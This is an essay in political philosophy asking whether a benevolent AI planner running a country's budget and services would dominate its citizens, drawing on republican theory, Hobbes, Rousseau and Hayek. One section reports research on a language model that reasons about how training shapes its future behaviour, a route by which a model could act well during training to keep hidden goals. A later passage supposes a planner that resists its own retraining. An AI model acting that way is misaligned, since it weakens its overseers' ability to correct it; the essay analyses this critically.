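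Lovett's view is attractive partly because it doesn't require ten million people to control anything together. Its weakness is that a reliable rule can still be a terrible one. If the AI planner announced that nobody over seventy would receive expensive cancer drugs, and stuck to it, patients could predict their treatment. Lovett can call such a rule unjust on other grounds, but he can't easily call it arbitrary. Pettit would have a reason to call the patients unfree, because they had no share in making the rule.

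If the AI planner obeys the court only because it is benevolent, the court does not constrain it from outside. Lovett and Pettit accept that, international institutions aside, only the people could control the state from outside. Lovett's view therefore also seems to require that the people have some power over the AI planner, though perhaps only enough to enforce its rules and not to write them.

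### Does only the probability of interference matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who defend a liberal view of freedom, think the power to interfere reduces your freedom only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush anyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating alone. Kramer grants that the giant dominates the people around him, but denies that this makes them less free.

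Carter and Kramer also respond to the example of the kindly master. They hold that a person's overall freedom depends on which actions she can combine. A slave may be able to speak his mind, but not to do so and also escape a beating. Or he may be able to go where he likes only if he keeps flattering his master. These missing combinations make him unfree in the ordinary liberal sense, as long as there is a serious chance that the master would punish him. If there were no such chance, Carter and Kramer would say that the master's power did not reduce the slave's freedom.

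The two theories therefore often agree about who is free. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, observes that this could be because they describe the same thing, or two things that usually occur together. Unchecked power has usually come with a good chance of misuse, but the benevolent AI planner separates the two, because its chance of misusing power is zero by assumption.

On Carter's view, the ten million may well be free, but the AI planner still removes options when it raises a tax, bans gas boilers or takes a field. Carter would count those as losses of freedom whoever was responsible. If parliament would have removed more options, he would say people are freer under the AI planner.

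Critics often complain that republicans ignore probability. Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans care about a different probability, the chance *s* that your protections hold if a powerful person turns hostile. If *h* is the chance that he turns hostile, the chance that he interferes with you is *h* × (1 − *s*). Suppose a master has only a 1 percent chance of turning hostile but no law restrains him, while a neighbour has a 50 percent chance but the law would stop him 98 times out of 100. Each has a 1 percent chance of interfering with you. Republicans say that only the master dominates you, because with him you rely on a low *h* instead of a high *s*.

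With the benevolent AI planner, both *h* and *s* are zero, so if malice is the worry, it is hard to say what the missing protection would have protected people from. Pettit answered in 2026 that being under another's power is itself a ground for concern, however unlikely that power is to be used. This probably won't persuade people who don't already feel that way. Simpson thinks the debate risks becoming a standoff over words, between those who say "She will not interfere, but she could" and those who say "She could interfere, but she will not".

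The standoff matters less in practice, because nobody could know that *h* was zero. A voter who was 99 percent sure of an AI planner's benevolence would still have a liberal reason to want protection from it, especially if it ran housing, energy, health and the budget at once. On Carter's view, people are free under unchecked AI rule only to the extent that the AI really is safe.

### Could anyone ever be free from domination?

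Simpson raises a different objection to Pettit. Pettit relies on the people to keep the state in check, so they must be able to act together against a government. But if they can do that, they can also act together against any one person. Each citizen is therefore at the mercy of either the state or everybody else.

Simpson's central case is a slave with three benevolent masters. No master alone is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree by Pettit's standards, since he does as he likes only by the masters' joint permission and has reason to flatter them.

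Simpson also describes a Dalit, a member of the group that others once called untouchable, drawing water from a shared village well. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that all his neighbours have sincerely come to reject caste. Only their convictions stop them from attacking him, and Pettit's theory doesn't count convictions as protection. Simpson concludes that nobody who lives among other people can have republican freedom. Carter (2019), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, makes a similar objection to a related theory, arguing that if even very improbable constraints make people unfree, unfreedom is everywhere.

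Lovett and Pettit reply that a collection of people does not have a power just because it would have one if it were organised. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Two men who live nearby might both want to attack her, but neither knows about the other, and asking around would be risky. They do not dominate her, because they could not act together as things stand. But the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century would dominate a Black customer, even if they let him drink his coffee, if they all knew that they would back up anyone who told him to leave.

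A democratic people can be organised in this way against an abusive government because it has civic groups, a shared memory of past protests and an expectation that others will join in. None of this gives it a plan for persecuting a random citizen. In 2026 Pettit compared the people to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

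This reply probably does keep republican freedom possible, but it weakens Pettit's case against the kindly master. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear three masters who could easily get organised, although on their view the masters don't dominate him yet. Pettit's case relied heavily on the slave's need to keep his master happy, and on this view people can have a similar need without anyone dominating them.

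The reply also makes popular control over an AI planner look fragile. People have the power to resist only while they expect one another to use it. Lovett and Pettit warn that this expectation can fail in "apathetic democracies", where people are too comfortable or indifferent to join a protest. Forty years of excellent housing and health care could easily make people that way. The AI planner would then dominate them without changing its behavior, because they could no longer stop it.

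Simpson's own conclusion is more favourable to benevolent rule. He thinks freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's restraint, which is why the older republican tradition put so much weight on civic virtue. If a neighbour's decency can be enough, perhaps an AI planner's can too. But we rely on our neighbours' decency because we can't live among people without doing so. That isn't a reason to start relying on an AI planner's decency as well, which would add a much more concentrated risk.

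### Is the real complaint inferiority?

In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. He thinks the slave's main complaint is having to live as another person's inferior. In *Replies*, a response to his critics, Kolodny calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of different worries, including a wish for insulation from invasion.

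Kolodny holds that only a human being can be your superior, and that ranking a person below a corporate body is a kind of category mistake. States still raise a problem, he says, because once you strip away "the robes and badges", a state is other people. He thinks officials can hold power without being anyone's superior under certain conditions. For example, they should use their power only for impersonal reasons and answer to citizens for it. All citizens should also have an equal opportunity to influence decisions, though Kolodny leaves open whether this is always necessary.

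There may be no people behind an AI planner that nobody controls. The ten million would not rank below it, and since none of them could influence it, none would have more influence than anyone else. On Kolodny's account, they might have no complaint of inferiority. They would have one if a ministry or a company could secretly adjust the planner, because everyone else would then be under the people who could adjust it. Kolodny accepts that being under an "alien power" may be objectionable even when that power is nobody's superior, but he thinks inferiority is more clearly objectionable.

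Pettit replies with the example of Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald great power over Nora. Pettit argues that, by Kolodny's standards, Torvald could solve Nora's problem by feeling only good will towards her and regretting his power, even if the law stayed the same. Pettit thinks she needs the law to change. He also points out that a mugger can dominate you for a few minutes without ranking above you in any social hierarchy.

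Some republicans have moved closer to Kolodny. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) defends the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's version of the theory, on which someone's ability to interfere with you counts as domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power. On this version, a stranger doesn't dominate you merely because they could attack you. The AI planner would still count as dominating the farmer, because the inequality between them is structural by design.

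The AI planner tests Kolodny's view better than slavery does, because slavery involves both power and inferiority, and it is hard to tell which of them we are reacting to. In the country of ten million, the citizens are all equal, the AI planner is kind, and nobody has any say. Since no citizen is inferior to another, someone who still thinks something is wrong must be objecting to the planner's power itself, or to the fact that its plans are no longer the people's own.

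## Can an AI system dominate anyone, or only the people behind it?

Anyone who objects to the AI planner's power assumes that it can have power over people. A flood can ruin a farmer's field, but it doesn't dominate her, because domination means subjection to another's will. Pettit prefers the old word "independency" to "independence" because he thinks the latter suggests freedom from every contingency, and he means only freedom from the will of others. If an AI planner has no will, it may be like the flood, and only the people who own or instruct it could dominate anyone. Some philosophers go further and argue that replacing officials with software would make people freer.

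### Rules that apply themselves

In *Rule by Automation*, the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022) start from a familiar weakness in the rule of law, which is that somebody has to apply the laws. Suppose the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if all citizens had an equal say in making that rule and can complain about a search afterwards, the officer largely decides what counts as suspicious. Pettit accepts such discretion provided, among other things, that people can contest decisions and have good reason to trust the officials. Sparks and Jayaram think the person facing the search is still at the officer's mercy.

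Software could apply many rules instead. A system that checks benefit claims against published criteria has no will, so on Pettit's definition it can't dominate the claimants. It also has no discretion or moods, so people with the same facts get the same answer, can plan around it, and don't need to flatter the system.

But the software may just carry out the will of whoever commissioned it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that people gain something even then, because officials have to fix the criteria in advance and can't adjust them for each person. They agree this isn't enough. If a bank's managers write a lending algorithm to serve the bank, and customers can't challenge it, the algorithm only encodes the managers' interests. Sparks and Jayaram therefore want the people's representatives to put such systems in place, citizens to be able to contest the results, and the software to use only criteria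 that everyone can accept.

Their argument covers administering, enforcing and adjudicating the law, which mostly means carrying out plans. It offers much less support for an AI planner. An instruction to "raise well-being fairly" contains no rule that software could apply to the last 100 million in the budget. Someone or something has to judge whether funding the cancer drug or the insulation is fairer, and automation only moves that judgment elsewhere. I-CONnect's *AI the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, an article on a constitutional law blog, warns that the judgment may move to a handful of designers and produce a "rule of coders". Designers have to balance competing aims centrally and in advance, whereas civil servants can do so as each case comes up.

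Sparks and Jayaram also borrow Kolodny's point that laws left behind by the dead may threaten equality less than laws our contemporaries make, because the dead can't be our social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of software. But unlike the dead, the AI planner would make thousands of new decisions a year.

Sparks and Jayaram are somewhat uneasy about their own conclusion. Someone who loses a case can blame the judge, and the judge may feel that blame. We can criticise software but can't sensibly resent it, and they suspect that a democratic community may need officials who are exposed to blame. Tasioulas (2023) raises a related worry about AI judges in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He argues that the debate has concentrated on whether their rulings would follow the law and neglected whether anyone could explain and answer for those rulings.

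### Systems that learn from examples

The claim that software has no discretion fits a written formula better than modern AI. Suppose one lending system refuses anybody whose debts exceed 40 percent of their income. An applicant can read that rule, check whether she meets it and argue that 40 percent is too strict. A second system has learned from 100,000 past loans, and it refuses her because her application resembles ones that failed. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a dissertation on AI and republican freedom, gives the example of a postcode. If the bank turned down most past applicants from one area, the system learns to turn down new ones, and if it then learns from its own refusals, the bias reinforces itself.

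In *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, de Zwart argues that public bodies using learned systems hold a new form of uncontrolled power. Citizens and officials have no shared knowledge of why the system decides as it does. Political questions start to look technical, and contesting a decision becomes practically impossible. He would prefer public bodies to use explicit rules, especially when the stakes are high. He sees promise in research that reduces complex models to simpler rules, but cautions that even these might not make government fully legitimate.

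Defenders of learned systems can point out that judges learn from examples too, and that nobody can read a judge's brain. Engineers can also test a learned system on a million invented applications before it decides a real one, which they couldn't do with a judge. This is a good reply for lending, where applications are much alike, but it is weaker for planning, because the biggest decisions, such as where to put 40,000 homes, have few close precedents to test against.

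An AI planner built on a language model could explain its decisions in words, but the explanation might not give the reasons that produced them. Even an accurate explanation would not give people control. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, imagines a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better, but nothing forces him to act in their interests.

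### The AI as a tool

If the AI is a tool, the people behind it do the dominating, and Maas mostly takes this view. She contrasts the people who shape a system (its developers and the organisations that use it) with the people it affects, and calls talk of technology itself dominating anyone "short-hand".

Her account of their power comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi. Someone has power over you if you can reach your goal only through something they do. A loan applicant needs the bank's approval, and the bank relies on its software, so the applicant depends on whoever designed and runs that software. How severely this dominates the applicant depends on whether she can go to another bank, how much the loan matters to her, and whether anyone has to answer for the result. The ten million have no other AI planner to go to, and theirs runs housing, energy, health and the budget. So whether anybody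 dominates them depends almost entirely on whether the people who shape the planner have to answer to them.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes companies that already hold such power without answering for it. When Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya minority, Facebook had to decide whether to block a government's posts. More recently, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI cut off his access to try to end the bid. Hamilton grants that this may seem reasonable. Miller stayed on the ballot and lost, but if the chatbot had won, the city would have had a mayor that needed a company's permission to operate.

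Hamilton thinks his argument complements Sparks and Jayaram's because they give the conditions under which automation would reduce domination, and he describes cases where those conditions fail. He wants companies to give users more control over algorithms. He also wants political institutions above the nation state, because a single government can rarely hold a multinational company to account.

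Hamilton is less clear about who the dominator is, since he often attributes the power to algorithms as well as to their makers. In one of his examples, a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices might give the surprise away. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. But nobody is trying to spoil the proposal, and in the definition Hamilton quotes from Pettit, unjust interference is more or less intentional. The example shows that people can behave as if they had a master when no one has any intentions towards them.

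The view of AI as a tool is also hard to apply to systems that surprise their makers. The AI planner's engineers might be unable to predict whether it will choose the drug or the insulation. Maas thinks this opacity makes developers harder to hold to account, but she doesn't think it reduces their power. That seems right as long as they could retrain the planner to choose differently, because having the power is enough for domination. If they couldn't, it would be odd to call the planner their tool.

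### The AI as an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) reports that republican theorists usually hold that a dominator must be able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. Organised groups such as companies can qualify, even though nobody thinks a company has feelings apart from those of the people in it. So an AI planner might be able to dominate people without being conscious, as long as it has fairly stable aims and can choose actions that serve them.

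In a 2022 footnote, Sparks and Jayaram dismissed AI with "something equivalent to a will" as remote from their present concerns. Such AI is less remote now that agents work through long tasks, divide them into steps and change course when a step fails. These agents clearly pursue goals in some sense, although the goals usually come from the person who set the task.

Some of what AI systems write while working also suggests a concern with more than the task. Training makes some kinds of output from a model more likely and others less. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about this process and takes it into account when deciding what to do. For example, it considers that training might reinforce a bad action and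 make similar ones more likely later. Højmark and Newman had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and it appeared in tests that never mentioned training.

They find this worrying because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that it keeps those goals and can act on them afterwards. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit came from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during training.

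This is far from proof that GLM-5.3 has a will. But anyone who sees AI as a tool is relying on its owners' ability to correct it, which they do mainly by training. Whether or not we say it has a will, a model that chose its behaviour partly to affect its own training would have some influence over how its owners corrected it, which no ordinary tool has.

Developers might try to solve the problem by making an AI system that is unable to want to harm us. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts the view that such a system would be too constrained to be an agent. A person who is unable to form a desire to torture a child for fun is still an agent. If Luck is right, giving the AI planner reliably good motives doesn't make it a tool.

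Luck mainly asks whether life under a friendly superintelligence would be so bad. He compares it with life under a God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good. People couldn't overthrow God or look him in the eye as an equal, so anyone who rejects a friendly AI on republican grounds should apparently also hope that God does not exist. Luck notes that even Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain a republic without domination.

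A strict republican could accept this and hope there is no God. Others can reply that we would know much less about whether an AI is good, since Luck's God is good by definition, while the evidence for an AI's goodness would come largely from the company selling it.

### An arrangement with no master

Perhaps domination doesn't need a dominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms have replaced human supervisors. The algorithms assign work and cut the hours of workers who fall behind, or dismiss them, usually with no way to appeal. Labour republicans described a similar kind of domination as industrial capitalism grew. They argued that a worker without land or tools may be free to leave any particular boss but still has to work for one. On their view, the way society distributed property dominated the worker before any employer did.

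Philosophers such as Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan think that social structures can dominate people in this way. Pettit and Lovett reply that structures only give some agents power over others. If every impersonal pressure counted as domination, nobody could ever escape it, which is one reason to side with Pettit and Lovett. But people made social structures and could change them, unlike the weather.

Maas combines both views. She asks whether a system that allocates childcare benefits already dominates her when she has no children but might have some later. Saying yes seems too broad. She then considers whether such systems dominate only groups that society already treats as inferior. This fits the real Dutch system, which indirectly discriminated against some ethnic groups, but it doesn't explain why teachers and scriptwriters were suddenly vulnerable when ChatGPT came out. She concludes that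 the problem comes from an economic order that lets innovators release new technology before there are rules for it.

On this account, innovators dominate everyone in a digital society all the time, because the next product might affect anyone. That looks at least as broad as the answer she rejected. And although she describes the domination as structural, she names successful innovators, and AI labs in particular, as the ones who dominate.

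An arrangement would more clearly have no master if a country adopted an AI planner because its competitors had. Investors might leave if the country refused, ministers might lose office if the investors left, and the company supplying the planner might lose the contract to a rival if it built in more human control. None of them could change the outcome alone. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures like these in their account of gradual disempowerment.

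The AI planner could be a tool in some respects and an agent or part of a masterless arrangement in others. If its makers could have changed a decision, they have power over the people it affects, whatever the planner itself is. If nobody could have changed it, the farmer who lost her field has no more control if the planner is an agent than if it is part of a masterless arrangement. Republicans say that domination requires a will partly so that floods and diseases don't count. But the AI planner would be an institution that people had set up and given power, so the lack of a will should not be enough to rule out domination.

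### Who wrote Claude's values?

Whoever writes an AI system's values has a lasting influence on what it does. Anthropic shapes the values of its Claude models with a published document it calls a constitution. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version consisted of short, precise rules that drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version, from January 2026, addresses Claude directly and favours good judgment and broad values, such as wisdom, over rigid rules. It also asks Claude to give priority, for now, to not undermining human oversight. Its primary author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, wrote it for a company, and no electorate can amend it.

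*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that a team in San Francisco determined the values of a system that operates in dozens of countries. Publishing the system's constitution makes it transparent, but transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is more positive, because a written constitution gives the public something to debate. When developers shape a model by paying large numbers of people to rate its answers, outsiders have little idea what values it has picked up.

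Debate can influence Anthropic, but on Pettit's account influence is not control if it lasts only as long as the company chooses to listen. Customers also have some power because they can leave. The Pentagon, for example, planned to phase out Anthropic, although its contractor Palantir was still using Claude. But leaving doesn't let customers rewrite Claude's constitution, and leaving would be much harder for a country whose housing, energy and health services all ran on the model.

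The public could write such a document. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from members of the public, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model performed as well as the company's own version or better. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* criticizes Anthropic for then ignoring the result in its products. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes "public constitutional AI", in which a political community adopts a model's rules in public, publishes its reasons and can amend the rules later. The proposal would require public authorship only for sufficiently important uses.

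It may matter that companies are writing these documents first. Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If a parliament commissioned an AI planner in 2040, much of the planner's character might date from the 2020s.

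So the ten million could write every word of their mandate and still not fully control what it meant. If their parliament told an AI planner to act "fairly", the planner would interpret the word using values a company had trained into it. Those values could determine whether the last 100 million went to the cancer patients or the damp flats.

### Who could change the plan?

Suppose the ten million license their AI planner from a foreign company and give it a general mandate that parliament can withdraw. The people and institutions below could all change what the planner does.

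| Who | What they could change | Does the public control them? |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The mandate, including whether to end it | Yes, through elections |
| The ministry that runs the planner | Its detailed instructions and the data it receives | Partly, through ministers, if the settings are public |
| Courts | Particular decisions that break the law | Indirectly, through the laws they apply |
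| Officials and firms that report figures | What the planner takes to be true about rents, costs or hospital beds | Partly, through audits and penalties |
| The company's owners and executives | The planner's values, its updates and whether it stays available | No, except where national law can reach them |
| The company's engineers | The details of training, perhaps without their employer noticing | No |
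| The company's home government | Whether the company may supply the planner, and on what terms | No, because it answers to other voters |
| Hackers | Anything they can get into | No |
| The AI planner | How it reads the mandate, and perhaps how training changes it | Only if people can notice and correct what it does |

The farmer can vote for a parliament that promises to spare her field, but several others in the table could overrule her without her finding out. For instance, an engineer abroad might adjust how much weight the planner gives to farmland, and the new plan would look like the result of an ordinary change in the forecast. The engineer needn't wish her harm or even know she exists.

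The country could reduce some of these powers by buying a copy of the model and running it in its own data centres. The company could then no longer change the planner with an update, and a foreign government would find it harder to cut off access. The model would still have the company's values. To replace them, parliament could order new training under a constitution that the public had written, if the country had engineers who could do it. Those engineers would be easier to hold to account than foreign ones, but they would have the same opportunity to change the plan unnoticed. If the planner could anticipate its retraining and adjust its behaviour in response, it would keep some influence over its own values whoever owned it.

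## If people tell the AI what they want, are its plans their own decisions?

Suppose the country has dealt with outside influence on the AI planner. It owns its copy of the model, the public wrote the values, and nobody tampers with the training. The ten million then vote to instruct the planner to "raise well-being fairly, within the constitution", and a year later it takes the farmer's field for 400 homes. If taking the field counts as the people's decision, the plan is theirs and they delegated only the work. Otherwise, they also delegated the decision to the planner.

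### Owning what you authorise

The answer most favourable to the AI planner, and one of the oldest, comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes took his terms from the theatre, where an actor speaks words that belong to somebody else. He calls the owner of those words the author, and he thinks attorneys and deputies work the same way. If you authorise a deputy to make an agreement, the agreement binds you as if you had made it yourself.

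Hobbes bases the state on this idea. The members of a disunited crowd agree with one another to authorise one man or one assembly, and to treat whatever that ruler does as their own act. People who voted against the ruler count as authors too. Hobbes even concludes that if the ruler kills a subject for trying to depose him, the subject is the author of his own punishment.

On this view, the taking of the farmer's field was her own act, however she voted. The same reasoning would cover the broadest instruction in the handover debate, Alexander's "please arrange the world as you see fit". It resembles the power of Hobbes's sovereign to use everyone's strength "as he shall think expedient". If humanity gave a godlike AI that instruction, whatever the AI did next would count as humanity's own decision.

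But Hobbes says people own everything their representative does only if they give him authority "without stint", meaning without limit. If they limit what he may do, they own only what they commissioned. The ten million have limited their AI planner to constitutional plans, so an unconstitutional plan would not be theirs. Among constitutional plans, though, the main limit is the word "fairly", and because the planner interprets that word itself, it has something close to authority without stint.

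Hobbes also describes people who are not authors of what is done on their behalf. A guardian acts for a child or a madman, who does not own the guardian's actions unless he later gains the use of reason and judges them reasonable. A people that could no longer follow its planner's reasons would be in a similar position, although, unlike the child or the madman, it would have voted for its guardian.

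In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1964) says Hobbes described only part of what representation means. She calls his definition "one-sided", because the representative gets the freedom to act while the people he represents get the obligations and the responsibility. Hobbes's sovereign doesn't have to consult his subjects or pursue their interests, though Pitkin's students often assumed he had to when they learned that he was a representative.

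Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* distinguishes several meanings of representation. One is authorisation, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, provides a standard for judging whether someone holds an office legitimately but not for judging what they do there. In a fuller sense, representatives act in people's interests and respond to what they want. Pitkin thought representatives must use their own judgment, since otherwise nobody would need them, but that the people must also in some sense be acting through them.

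A benevolent AI planner would, by assumption, act in people's interests, but it is doubtful whether people would be acting through it. Pitkin points out that Hobbes never claims the punished rebel wanted his punishment, only that he authorised it. Hobbes's theory therefore identifies who is responsible for an action, who may not be the person who decided on it. For example, someone who signs a blank cheque owes the money even though somebody else chose the amount.

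### What Rousseau would let people hand over

A century later, Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can hand over its power but not its will. It can say that it wants what a certain man wants today, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because a will cannot bind itself in advance. Rousseau thinks a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people.

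He adds that a ruler's will could always match the people's only by chance. This objection is weaker against an aligned AI, because its makers would have trained it to match. But Rousseau wants more than a match. G. D. H. Cole explains in his introduction to *The Social Contract* that the general will, Rousseau's term for a people's shared will for the common good, requires both that the government do what is best for the community and that the community have willed it.

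Rousseau still allows a great deal of delegation. He calls government "a commission, an employment", which the people can limit, change or take back whenever they like. The government applies the laws to particular cases, but the people must make them. In the chapter *Deputies or Representatives*, he says that any law the people have not ratified in person is void, and that the English are free only while they are electing their parliament.

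If that is right, no large modern democracy governs itself, and replacing a parliament with an AI planner would not reduce people's self-rule. This standard is too strict to be much use. But we can let an elected parliament make the general rules and still keep Rousseau's distinction between making rules and applying them.

A consistent planner can make general rules through single decisions that look like applying a rule, such as taking one field or spending the last 100 million on insulation. It would choose the insulation for a reason, perhaps that a child with decades ahead of her has a stronger claim than a patient over seventy, and would then use that reason in the next hundred decisions about health. The result would be a general rule about age that nobody had voted on. An inconsistent planner would avoid making such rules, but only by treating similar people differently for no reason.

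Rousseau describes a figure similar to the AI planner. He thinks a people always wants what is good for it but often can't see what that is, so somebody has to draft its laws. The ideal drafter would be a "superior intelligence" that understood every human passion and felt none of them, but it would have no right to enact laws. Rousseau cites the Roman officials who drafted laws for the republic and told the people that no proposal could become law without their consent. An AI planner in their position could propose plans but not adopt them.

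Rousseau says that lawgivers have always claimed their laws came from the gods, because ordinary people cannot understand the lawgivers' reasons. People who believed this would vote freely, but their vote would have little to do with the merits of the law. A parliament would be doing much the same if it passed every plan because the AI planner had never been wrong.

Rousseau also lets silence count as consent, as long as the people are free to object. That could justify letting a plan take effect unless parliament vetoes it. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to the judgments inside the plan, since people can't object to choices they don't know about.

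### Why an instruction doesn't pick a plan

Most of those judgments are needed because the instruction is incomplete. Suppose the cancer drug would give each of the 2,000 patients one more healthy year, or 2,000 years in total. Insulating the 10,000 flats would save half a healthy year for one child in each flat, or 5,000 years. The flats should get the money if fairness means counting everyone's health equally, but the patients should get it if fairness means helping whoever is in the greatest danger. Someone who compares whole lives might favour the children even if the totals were reversed, because the patients have already had seventy years.

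Citizens could write a longer mandate to say which reading they meant, but that would raise further questions. If they told the planner to put the worst off first, they would also have to say whether a dying pensioner is worse off than a wheezing child. If they answered that, they would still have to say how many cases of childhood asthma outweigh one pensioner's death. If the mandate settled every such question in advance, the citizens would have written the plan themselves. Any mandate that saves them work leaves the planner some choices, including some about what to aim for.

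A very capable AI planner might fill the gaps by working out what people want. This could work well where people have a settled view they forgot to write down. But Pitkin, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, says a political representative acts for people "without a single interest", most of whom seem unable to form an explicit will on political questions. People who have weighed cancer drugs against damp flats disagree, and if most citizens have never done so, they may have no view for the planner to discover.

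The economist Friedrich Hayek made this kind of disagreement central to his case against socialism. "Planning and Democracy", a chapter of his *Road to Serfdom* (1944), argues that directing a whole economy requires a complete code of values that ranks every need against every other. No society has such a code. Its members can still agree that they want a plan, because phrases like "the general welfare" hide how little they agree about the plan's aims. Hayek compares them to travellers who commit to a journey together before choosing a destination, and may end up making a trip that most of them don't want.

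The problem grows with the scope of the plan. People who disagree about religion and taxes can still build a sewer together. But Hayek, in a passage reprinted by FEE (2015), an American free-market foundation, says that planners cannot confine themselves to such tasks. They have to produce "agreement on everything" before they can act. In his account, parliament fails to agree, people lose patience with it, and the decisions pass to experts, who have to choose between the competing goals themselves.

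Hayek expected this process to lead towards dictatorship, which was too pessimistic, at least about moderate planning. Many countries have since run health services and built public housing while remaining democracies. They did so by bargaining over one budget at a time, and voters could remove a government whose bargains they disliked, whereas the ten million would skip the bargaining.

His better-known objection to planning is that no central office could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and AI may well weaken it. The objection about values doesn't depend on how much the planner knows, because even perfect knowledge of what each person wants may not determine what they want as a group.

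### Three blocs and three plans

For example, the ten million might fall into three equal blocs, each with its own idea of fairness. Bloc A thinks fairness means helping those in greatest need, Bloc B thinks it means helping as many people as possible, and Bloc C cares most about future generations. One of the AI planner's three possible plans spends heavily on hospitals, another on homes, and the third on a cleaner electricity grid.

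| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (greatest need) | Hospitals | Homes | Grid |
| B (greatest number) | Homes | Grid | Hospitals |
| C (future generations) | Grid | Hospitals | Homes |

Blocs A and C prefer hospitals to homes, so hospitals beat homes two to one. Blocs A and B prefer homes to the grid, so homes beat the grid by the same margin. But blocs B and C prefer the grid to hospitals, so the grid beats hospitals. Whichever plan the country adopts, two thirds of its people would prefer one of the others.

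The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They give great power to whoever sets the order of the votes. Suppose parliament compares two of the plans and then puts the winner up against the third. If it starts with hospitals and homes, hospitals win and then lose to the grid. If it starts with homes and the grid, homes win and then lose to hospitals. The plan left out of the first vote always wins, so a chairman who knows the blocs' preferences can get any of the plans passed by choosing the order.

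An AI planner that knew every citizen's ranking would have the same power. It could also ask how strongly people felt. If each citizen gave ten points to their first choice, five to their second and none to their third, all three plans would tie. If Bloc A wanted homes almost as much as hospitals and gave homes nine points, homes would win. But somebody has to decide that one person's nine means as much as another's, and citizens who understood the system would exaggerate how strongly they felt.

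Neat cycles are probably uncommon. When opinions run along a single line from left to right, a position near the middle can usually beat every rival in a head-to-head vote. This doesn't hold for dividing money. If each bloc wants as much of the 100 million as it can get, an equal split loses to one that gives A and B 50 million each. C can then break up that majority by offering B 60 million and keeping 40 million for itself. A can break up the new majority the same way, and so on. An AI planner that ran housing, energy, health and the budget together would constantly be dividing money.

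All three blocs could vote for the mandate to "raise well-being fairly", since each would interpret "fairly" in its own way. The mandate might pass unanimously and still give the planner no way to choose among the three plans. Whatever rule the planner used to break the tie would then determine the country's policy on that question.

Human parliaments also break ties, through party leaders, committee chairs and private deals, but their members can see and count the votes. Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that this gives the losers a reason to accept the result. When a language model merges people's opinions into a decision, nobody can inspect the rule it used, and another run might give a different answer, so a citizen who preferred hospitals could not tell whether she had lost fairly.

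An AI planner could try to escape the cycle by inventing a fourth plan that everyone liked better. Lazar and Manuali describe an experiment in which GPT-4 read people's opinions and wrote new statements to represent them. 84 percent of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But Lazar and Manuali suspect that such statements may win approval by being vague enough to hide disagreement. "Raise well-being fairly" would win its unanimous vote for the same reason.

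### Sending the question back

If every useful mandate leaves some goals open, the plan remains the people's own decision only if someone other than the planner settles those goals, or if the planner settles them in a way the people control. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson develops this argument for government agencies, whose unelected officials have long faced the same problem.

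Richardson argues that officials help choose the ends of policy, rather than only finding the means to ends the legislature has chosen. Laws often set vague and conflicting aims, so officials have to decide what those aims amount to. He also doesn't think that cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on every effect and adds up the prices, can replace reasoning about ends. It takes people's existing preferences as given, but public debate is partly meant to change them.

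Richardson thinks officials specify vague aims by adding details about who, what, when and how, until the aims are definite enough to act on. "Shorten the wait for social housing" might become "house every family with children within two years". Several specifications usually fit the original aim, and officials can't choose between them by logic alone. For Richardson, an agent can specify an aim without ruling if it is part of a public process of reasoning in which citizens can respond to its proposals and their representatives can revise the aim.

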